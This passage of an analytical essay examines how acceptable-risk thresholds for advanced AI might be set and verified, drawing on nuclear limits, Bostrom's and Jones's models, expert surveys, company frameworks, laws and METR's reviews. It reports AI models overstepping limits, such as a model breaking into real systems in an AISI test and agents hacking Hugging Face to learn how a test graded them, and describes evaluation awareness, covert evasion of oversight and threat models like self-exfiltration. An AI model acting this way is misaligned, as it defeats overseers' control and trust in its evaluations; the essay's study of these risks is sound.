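A simpler way to set a limit doesn't require deciding how much worse eight billion deaths are than one. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly chance of being killed by it is the same as the yearly chance that it happens. An extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore exceed the limit Britain applies to the risk of death for one person living near a nuclear plant.

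Current estimates of extinction risk are well above the British limit. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. That averages about 1% a year, a hundred times the limit. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Musk up to 20%. So Russell's conclusion holds even if his meltdown figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand, provided that the estimates are anywhere near right. Russell himself testified that the risk is very difficult to quantify and that he couldn't say where the widely quoted numbers came from.

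### Yearly limits and a single gamble

Russell gives inconsistent figures for how far AI exceeds the limit. In Whitworth's interview, he says the systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but in Koch's report the factor is 10 million. The difference seems to come from whether the risk is counted in total or per year. Dividing 1 in 10 by 1 in 100 million gives 10 million, but this compares a total risk with a yearly limit. Spreading the 10% evenly over a century gives a risk of 0.1% a year, which matches the interview's range of 100,000 to a million times the limit. Spreading it over a decade gives one million to ten million times the limit.

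A yearly limit suits a nuclear reactor because the reactor is dangerous every year it runs. The danger from superintelligence may be concentrated in a few years, after which people will either have survived the transition or not. In that case, a regulator would need to limit the risk of the whole transition. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 million adds up to about 1 in a million over a century, but nuclear practice doesn't establish whether it is acceptable to run the whole century's risk at once.

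Regulators can also check and correct nuclear limits because accidents recur. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, the world would see one such accident every 25 years on average. Regulators could compare that rate with the actual record, as they do in aviation, and after an accident they could find the cause and tighten the rules. If a limit on extinction risk were set too high and extinction followed, nobody would be left to correct it. That is a good reason to set it lower than a limit for local accidents, but it also means that no safety record can show whether developers are keeping to it.

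The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, is a well-known precedent for a single risk to everybody. Physicists considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the news article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT now want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The test is a closer precedent for AI than a reactor is, but it is weak evidence about where a limit should be. Compton was recalling a secret wartime decision fourteen years later, and his figure was an estimate that he found low enough, so he might also have approved the test at a higher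 risk, such as one in 30,000.

According to Koch's report of the Munich talk, Russell also said that people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit of nuclear power is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. The nuclear limit therefore already includes a judgment about what the electricity is worth when there are other ways to generate it. Anyone who applies the same limit to AI assumes that people would lose similarly little by going without advanced AI.

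### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects that assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is replying to Russell, among others, who accused companies of playing Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain at a 2024 summit organised by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Bostrom points out that humanity, unlike a player who puts down the revolver, would not be safe if it stopped, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will be dead within several decades unless medicine improves enormously. He thinks that superintelligence could bring that improvement by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once, but who will die of the disease without it.

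Bostrom's calculations use a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The alternative, an *impersonal* view, also counts people whose birth depends on what is decided now. Bostrom chose the person-affecting view to study one side of the question, and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

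(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at 33%. The result depends less on the assumption that every year of life is equally valuable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he allows for this, using a typical figure from health economics research, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. This lowers the acceptable risk in the simple model only from 97% to 93%.

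Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Expected years of life are highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

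(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This rearrangement of Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is in effect a risk threshold. It doesn't depend on how dangerous the system was initially. The table applies it to a system that starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait, from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
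| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

In the second row, the risk is 19%, and another year of work would cut it by about two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, about four-fifths of whom would have survived the launch, so the harm from the delay roughly equals the benefit. The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, only a short wait is needed.

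These thresholds are millions of times higher than Russell's. A large part of the gap comes from Bostrom's assumption that nothing except superintelligence will extend life much. He acknowledges that a medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence would make longer delays worthwhile. For example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, waiting 50 years to launch might make sense, because most people alive today could expect to live to see the launch.

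A more detailed version of the model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In this version, the best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom says none of this implies a particular policy on its own, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm.

### If future generations count

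The surgery comparison works only if the patient's life is all that is at stake. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on whether future lives count. Roughly 170,000 people die each day, so a ten-year delay means about 620 million deaths that a successful launch might have prevented. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allows. If 8 trillion people could live in the future and their lives count equally, a cut of 0.008 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000, is enough.

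So a person who cares as much about future generations as about people alive today should accept much less risk and be willing to wait far longer than Bostrom's tables suggest. This isn't a case for never building superintelligence, because giving it up for good would also put future generations at risk if it could protect humanity from engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

People can care about those who come after them without fully accepting the impersonal view. Bostrom considers old people who would prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and replies that young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these preferences might cancel out. That may be true of living relatives, but it leaves out anyone who wants humanity to continue for its own sake.

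### What people would pay to avoid a 1% risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures the stakes in money. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure, called the *value of a statistical life*, reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not what they would accept to die for certain. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

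In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones applies this value to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next ten to twenty years, the sum equals 5% to 10% of income each year until then. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit the danger from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

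The best level of safety spending depends on how much risk the money removes, as well as on willingness to pay. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. He also assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

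All of these figures leave out future generations. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, the best share in the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Jones's model assumes that AI will be developed and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. It doesn't set a limit on risk above which AI shouldn't be built. In the main case, a planner who followed Jones's advice would spend a sixth of national output on safety and still face a 0.67% risk over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. That annual risk is nearly 70,000 times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

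### Why the curvature of utility matters

To set a risk limit using economics, an analyst has to know how much risk people would accept for the benefits of AI. Jones studied this question in a 2024 paper, which assumed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

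An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists call this the *curvature* of utility, where utility measures how well off somebody is. In the formula Jones uses, the number θ (theta) describes how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Each time income doubles, that value halves if θ is 1, falls to a quarter if θ is 2, and falls to an eighth if θ is 3.

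This simplified calculation uses Jones's formula and his estimate that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of current consumption. Over 40 years, that is 4.5 years of consumption for each year lived. Suppose AI would make everyone ten or a thousand times richer without changing how long they live. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking in return.

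| Curvature (θ) | Everyone ten times richer | Everyone a thousand times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 61% |
| 2 | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

When θ, the curvature of utility, is 1, more wealth always justifies more risk. When θ is 2, a year of life is worth 4.5 now and could never be worth more than 5.5, however rich people became, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk above about 18%. The higher θ is, the less risk people should accept to become richer, because someone who is already comfortable would gain little from more wealth but could lose a great deal.

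Longer lives raise the acceptable risk, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. If AI made people ten times richer and also doubled their remaining years from 40 to 80, the acceptable risk at a θ of 2 would rise from 17% to 58%. In his 2024 paper, Jones calls it surprising that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Bostrom's results are so permissive for the same reason. The highest figures in both papers therefore apply only if superintelligence would greatly extend life.

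Even the lowest figure in the table, 10%, is far above what any safety regulator would accept. It is this high partly because the calculation compares taking the gamble with getting none of the wealth. If people could get most of that wealth from safer systems a few years later, only the extra wealth from hurrying would count in favour of the risk, and the acceptable level would be much lower. The value of $10 million also comes from choices about small risks, so it may be a poor guide to what people would accept in return for a one in ten chance that everyone they know will die.

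### Who is entitled to choose

A heart patient consents to surgery by signing a form, but in Bostrom's version of the operation, one surgeon can operate on everyone in the world, including those who refused. Russell objected to this lack of consent in Whitworth's interview, asking who had the right to make humanity go extinct "without asking us".

The people exposed to the risk would disagree about how much is acceptable. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. By his formula, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a person who expects to live ten more years does best if the launch takes place at a risk of 48%, while a person who expects sixty more years should want to wait until it falls to 13%. Individual consent can't settle this disagreement. Requiring everyone's agreement would allow any one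 person to prevent the launch, and any other rule would impose the risk on somebody who objects, so some political process has to decide for everyone.

AI companies are badly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their owners and staff receive a large share of the profits from an early launch, while the risk falls on everybody. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's view that each chief executive would like to stop racing but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove them. Russell calls it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private firms take such a gamble. According to NDTV, he has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

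Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators for the task. Regulators answer to elected governments and can make every company in a country obey the same limit. But a government that wants its own companies to win an AI race also has a conflict of interest, and it may know much less about the systems than their developers do.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about this directly. They invited 379 people: 268 members of the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for statements about who should set thresholds and how to justify a risk threshold.

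| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| *Who should set thresholds* | |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| *What should justify a risk threshold* | |
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Limits in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
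| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds received the lowest score in the survey. Participants agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). They did not want governments to decide alone either, and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected.

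They were much less sure how to find the number. Expert opinion, industrial limits and cost-benefit analysis received almost identical, lukewarm support, and participants tended to agree that limits from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82). They had firmer views on the structure of a threshold, favouring one like Britain's nuclear arrangement, with an upper limit (1.25), a lower limit (0.91) and the ALARP duty between them (0.90).

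The survey is better evidence of what AI policy specialists think than of what the public would accept. Nearly half of the participants who gave their location lived in the United States or Britain. The questions also presupposed thresholds, which the researchers acknowledge may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

Participants gave more support to taking advice from AI companies (1.12) than from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or from the general public (0.66). Some argued that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason for specialists to estimate the risk, but not for them alone to decide how much risk to accept, which is a value judgment. A public inquiry like the one behind Britain's nuclear limits could give other people a say in that decision, but extinction would affect everyone, and one country's inquiry could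 not represent all the people at risk. Participants wanted thresholds to be harmonised internationally (1.14), but no existing regulator has authority over every country that could build such a system.

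## Whether AI risk can be checked against a threshold

Suppose a political process set a limit of 0.001 additional biological attacks a year. An inspector would then have to decide whether a particular model meets it. The model is a few weeks old, no attack of this kind has ever happened, and the only detailed estimate of the risk comes from the company that wants to sell the model. Critics of risk thresholds argue that the inspector can't make this decision, and that a limit doesn't protect people if no one can check whether it is met.

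In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims that an outsider could verify or refute. She finds it hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk that people lose control of AI, even a few months ahead.

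### Too few disasters to count

If attacks happen at random and at a steady rate, T years without one show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T a year. Showing in this way that the rate is below 0.001 a year would take about 3,000 years without an attack. One year without an attack rules out only rates above about three a year, and by then the company has probably replaced the model.

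Extreme harms make the record even less informative. If 99 out of 100 attacks each kill a hundred people and the other kills a million, the average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, and 99% of that comes from the one large attack. A record of twenty attacks would probably not include one that large, so its average would be a hundred.

Aircraft designers can't observe a rate of one in a billion either, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which they can test. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, dividing an attack into steps and giving different steps to different experts to assess. Researchers can measure some of these steps. For example, they can give one group of novices access to a model and another group only the internet, and count how many in each group complete a laboratory task.

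The model itself is harder to analyse part by part. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers build it by fitting an enormous number of internal values to data, rather than by assembling designed components. Developers therefore have no blueprint from which to calculate how often it will fail, and its behaviour in the laboratory doesn't reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

Errors in the steps also multiply. Suppose a risk model has five steps, and each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the final figure is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. If the five estimates rest on the same mistaken assumption and all err the same way, the factor is 243. Using separate assessors makes independent errors more likely, and it also makes the result harder to manipulate. But assessors who have read the same papers and talked to the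 same colleagues will still share some mistakes.

An estimate that could be off by a factor of 12 is still good enough to decide clear cases. The unguarded model in the earlier worked example would add 0.02 attacks a year. A twelfth of that is 0.0017, which still exceeds the limit of 0.001, so the inspector can reject the model. The estimate for the version with safeguards was exactly at the limit, so the inspector can't tell whether that version complies. A cautious regulator could require a central estimate of one-twelfth of the limit, but the safeguards would then have to remove 99.6% of the added risk instead of 95%.

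### What the existing estimates look like

The Forecasting Research Institute published one of the more useful estimates in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If an AI model could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5%. With better safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, it fell back to 0.4%. (Most of the specialists expected no model to have this ability before 2030, though tests indicated that one already did.)

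Those figures strongly support the safeguards, which would remove most of the added risk, but they are much less useful for checking a threshold. The remaining marginal risk is the difference between 0.4% and 0.3%. Both numbers are rough judgments and have been rounded, so the difference could be anywhere from zero to 0.2 percentage points. That range is too wide for an inspector to check a limit like the first official's 1 in 10,000, which is 0.01 percentage points.

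*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, tries to connect such estimates to test results. It presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' techniques and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The inputs are an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Human experts judged what a given score would mean for each quantity, then revised their answers after seeing one another's. Language models playing the part of experts supplied further estimates. The team then sampled from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total risk.

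This method lets a company see which step contributes most to the risk and update the total when a new model scores higher. Its weakest part is the link between a benchmark score and a real attack, which still depends on judgment. The simulated experts can produce estimates cheaply, but their agreement should not count as independent confirmation because they learned from much the same text.

For loss of control, the ranges are far wider. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). They run from whether people can build AI agents with advanced planning abilities by 2070, through whether they have strong incentives to do so and whether alignment is hard, to whether misaligned agents seek power, take it from all of humanity, and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. He gave each step a probability, assuming that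 the earlier ones had happened:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

He later raised his total to more than 10%. Reviewers who worked through the same argument reached totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, the highest nearly four million times the lowest. Splitting the problem into steps showed them where they disagreed but did little to narrow the range, so an inspector could find a reviewer to support almost any verdict on whether the risk meets a threshold.

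### Near misses

When accidents are rare, safety engineers study near misses. AI developers now have near misses to study, because in 2026 several models broke into real computer systems during tests.

The clearest rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate is probably between about 11% and 35%, a much narrower range than any estimate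 of the probability of catastrophe.

But this figure is the rate of misbehaviour in one test, with the safeguards off and internet access available. To estimate the risk of mass deaths from it, an analyst still has to estimate how often those conditions arise in ordinary use, how often the misbehaviour would be serious, and how often someone would stop it.

A count of incidents also depends on how well people search for them. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and later found a fourth incident there. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and found no others as serious.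 A first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million of these transcripts, so four in 481 million is less reassuring than it looks. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation.

People also disagree about what the incidents are evidence of. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. AI safety researchers have largely treated such cases as a crisis of alignment, meaning a failure to give models the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and that of cybersecurity specialists. Anthropic at first told Congress that its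 own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The two explanations imply different risks. If a wrong setting caused the break-ins, correcting it should bring the rate close to zero. If the models tend to pursue a task past the limits people set, they will probably do it again wherever another limit fails. Near misses are still the best data available, and they are good enough to correct an estimate that is badly wrong. But nobody can tell from them which explanation is right until developers have fixed the settings and watched what happens next.

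### Failures that nobody listed

A risk model adds up only the dangers its developers thought of. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had contained a gap for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a cybersecurity blogger, notes that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that it changed its assessment of chemical and biological risk for the past period. Anyone who had multiplied the added risk by the share of dangerous requests this classifier was supposed to let through would have had the wrong answer for most of a year, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the error.

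In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. Even a systematic list would be hard to complete, because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and programs they connect it to.

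One reply is to require a *safety case*, in which the developer argues step by step from evidence that the risk is low enough to accept. The developer might argue that the model can't do serious damage, that the controls around it would prevent such damage, or that it is unlikely to try. This shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, who must also write down every assumption on which the argument depends.

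The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims, the seventh of which is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic had identified eight ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself to outside computers. Because the claim is in writing, a critic can propose a ninth way. However, the main support for the claim is that the staff thought hard and found these eight.

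Touzet and colleagues also point out that safety cases don't aim to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator with a numerical threshold would still need the case to include a risk model. Touzet and colleagues would like developers to build systems that can be mathematically proven safe, at least for the worst harms, but this isn't possible with current models.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it, which weakens evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its alignment tests were. More tests of the same kind won't help much if the model can tell it is being tested.

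### Who makes the estimate

The company that makes the estimate also earns money if the estimate is low. Outside verification is the obvious response, and it has made real progress. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent review by METR. METR's own pilot assessment a few months later, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

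Reviewers have disagreed with the companies. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from automated AI research. In August, Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low". METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

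The public can't check the reviewers' work. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern if one fears an AI race. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but must take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

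Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Verification against a threshold is limited at present because nobody has invented the method of measurement it needs, though an honest assessor with full access can still catch a company that skews its figures.

### Measured against what

A limit on marginal risk needs a baseline, and a company can pick one that suits it. Suppose the baseline is a world that already contains all the earlier models, and each new model adds 0.0009 attacks a year. Each model stays under a limit of 0.001, but after ten releases the total has risen by 0.009, nine times the limit.

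Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions restrain OpenAI, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

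Legislators can prevent the slide by fixing the baseline in law. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, a developer need not count the risk from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't discount a risk just because a rival's model provides the same information.

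A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate as conditions change, as with Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company expects trouble to become possible when AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began to speed it up. Testing this requires knowing how fast Anthropic's researchers would work today without AI, but there are no such researchers to observe. The company concluded, with less confidence than before, that the pace had not doubled, while METR thought it might have.

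### What the companies call unacceptable

The table compares three published policies on severe risks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the company applied it in August 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | What calls for stronger safeguards | Highest tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
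| Anthropic | Catastrophe from misaligned models, automated AI research, or chemical and biological weapons | Set abilities, such as doubling the pace of AI progress | None given; the company rates risk in words |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A model that could amplify existing routes to such harm, or open new ones | None given; safeguards must "sufficiently" minimise the risk |
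| Google DeepMind | Severe harm from misuse, automated AI research or loss of control | A "critical capability level", such as substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon | None given; the remaining risk must be acceptable |

Of the three frameworks, OpenAI's comes closest to setting a risk threshold, because it states how much harm counts as severe. None of the three states what probability of that harm would be acceptable. If OpenAI's staff thought a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to thousands of deaths, they couldn't use the framework to determine whether that risk was too high.

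Crossing a threshold may also have fewer consequences than it used to. The campaigner Nathan Calvin, cited by Mowshowitz, complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral promise to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues covers the field more widely. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored all twelve policies on each. For risk tolerance, they wanted a company to state the maximum risk it would accept as a probability and a severity, and to tie that limit to measurable warning signs and safeguards.

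All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any numerical or verbal condition that an outsider could measure. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. Its lowest score among the study's four areas would have been 39%, on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance. It would have scored 75% on governance.

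The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some of the researchers had also worked on the earlier proposal that the benchmark follows. The study would have given credit for a measurable condition in words, but few companies offered one. This weakens the objection, which a sceptic about numerical thresholds might raise, that the companies scored badly for declining to invent numbers.

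### The European code and American laws

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and largely decide what form those criteria take. Developers normally define risk tiers by capability for each of four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. Developers may also include risk estimates in the definitions, but don't have to.

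The developer must then leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, changes in the danger and safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model before continuing. The Code also calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, again in no fixed format, so either a percentage range or a label such as "moderate" would comply. Two companies could comply with the Code while accepting risks that differ a hundredfold, and the regulator might be unable to tell.

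American legislators have mostly defined how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. In California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how they assess them. They face fines of up to $1 million for breaking their own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

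The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Both bills would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of such harm.

The word "unreasonable" appears where a nuclear regulator would specify a frequency. Courts are used to applying it, and after a disaster they could ask whether the developer took the precautions a careful company would take. That gives developers some reason to be careful without anyone having to estimate a probability. But an inspector has very little to apply before a release. The severity figures alone don't help, because nearly every powerful model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths.

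### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

Anthropic's August 2026 report is the fullest attempt so far by a company to show that the risk from misalignment in its own models is acceptable. It covers the models in use on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company had not released. The report rates the risk with a single word, "low". Bowman and colleagues had called it "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025, and Anthropic rated it very low but higher than before in April 2026. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the rise since April to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

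To reach the verdict, Anthropic divided the possible harm into parts, including harm from misalignment it already knew about and harm from severe misalignment it hadn't found, which might affect everything a model does or appear only in particular situations. For each part, it considered how likely the misalignment was, how much harm it might do and how likely the company was to prevent that harm. The first of the eight claims, which supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Finding no sign of a hidden plot is good evidence that there is none only if this claim is true.

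METR's reviewers had limited means of testing this. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They finished before Anthropic published its own assessment of the British test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs.

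Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

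Their doubt about the methods matters more than their agreement with the conclusion. To use invented numbers, suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that the risk is low. If Anthropic's methods would return "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low, but also in 70% of cases where it is high, a "low" result raises that probability only to 58%.

The first official also could not compare the verdict with her limit of 1 in 10,000. Anthropic and METR could both say "low" while one meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. If each gave a probability range, even one covering a factor of a thousand, she would learn more than she does from the word and could see whether the two really agreed.

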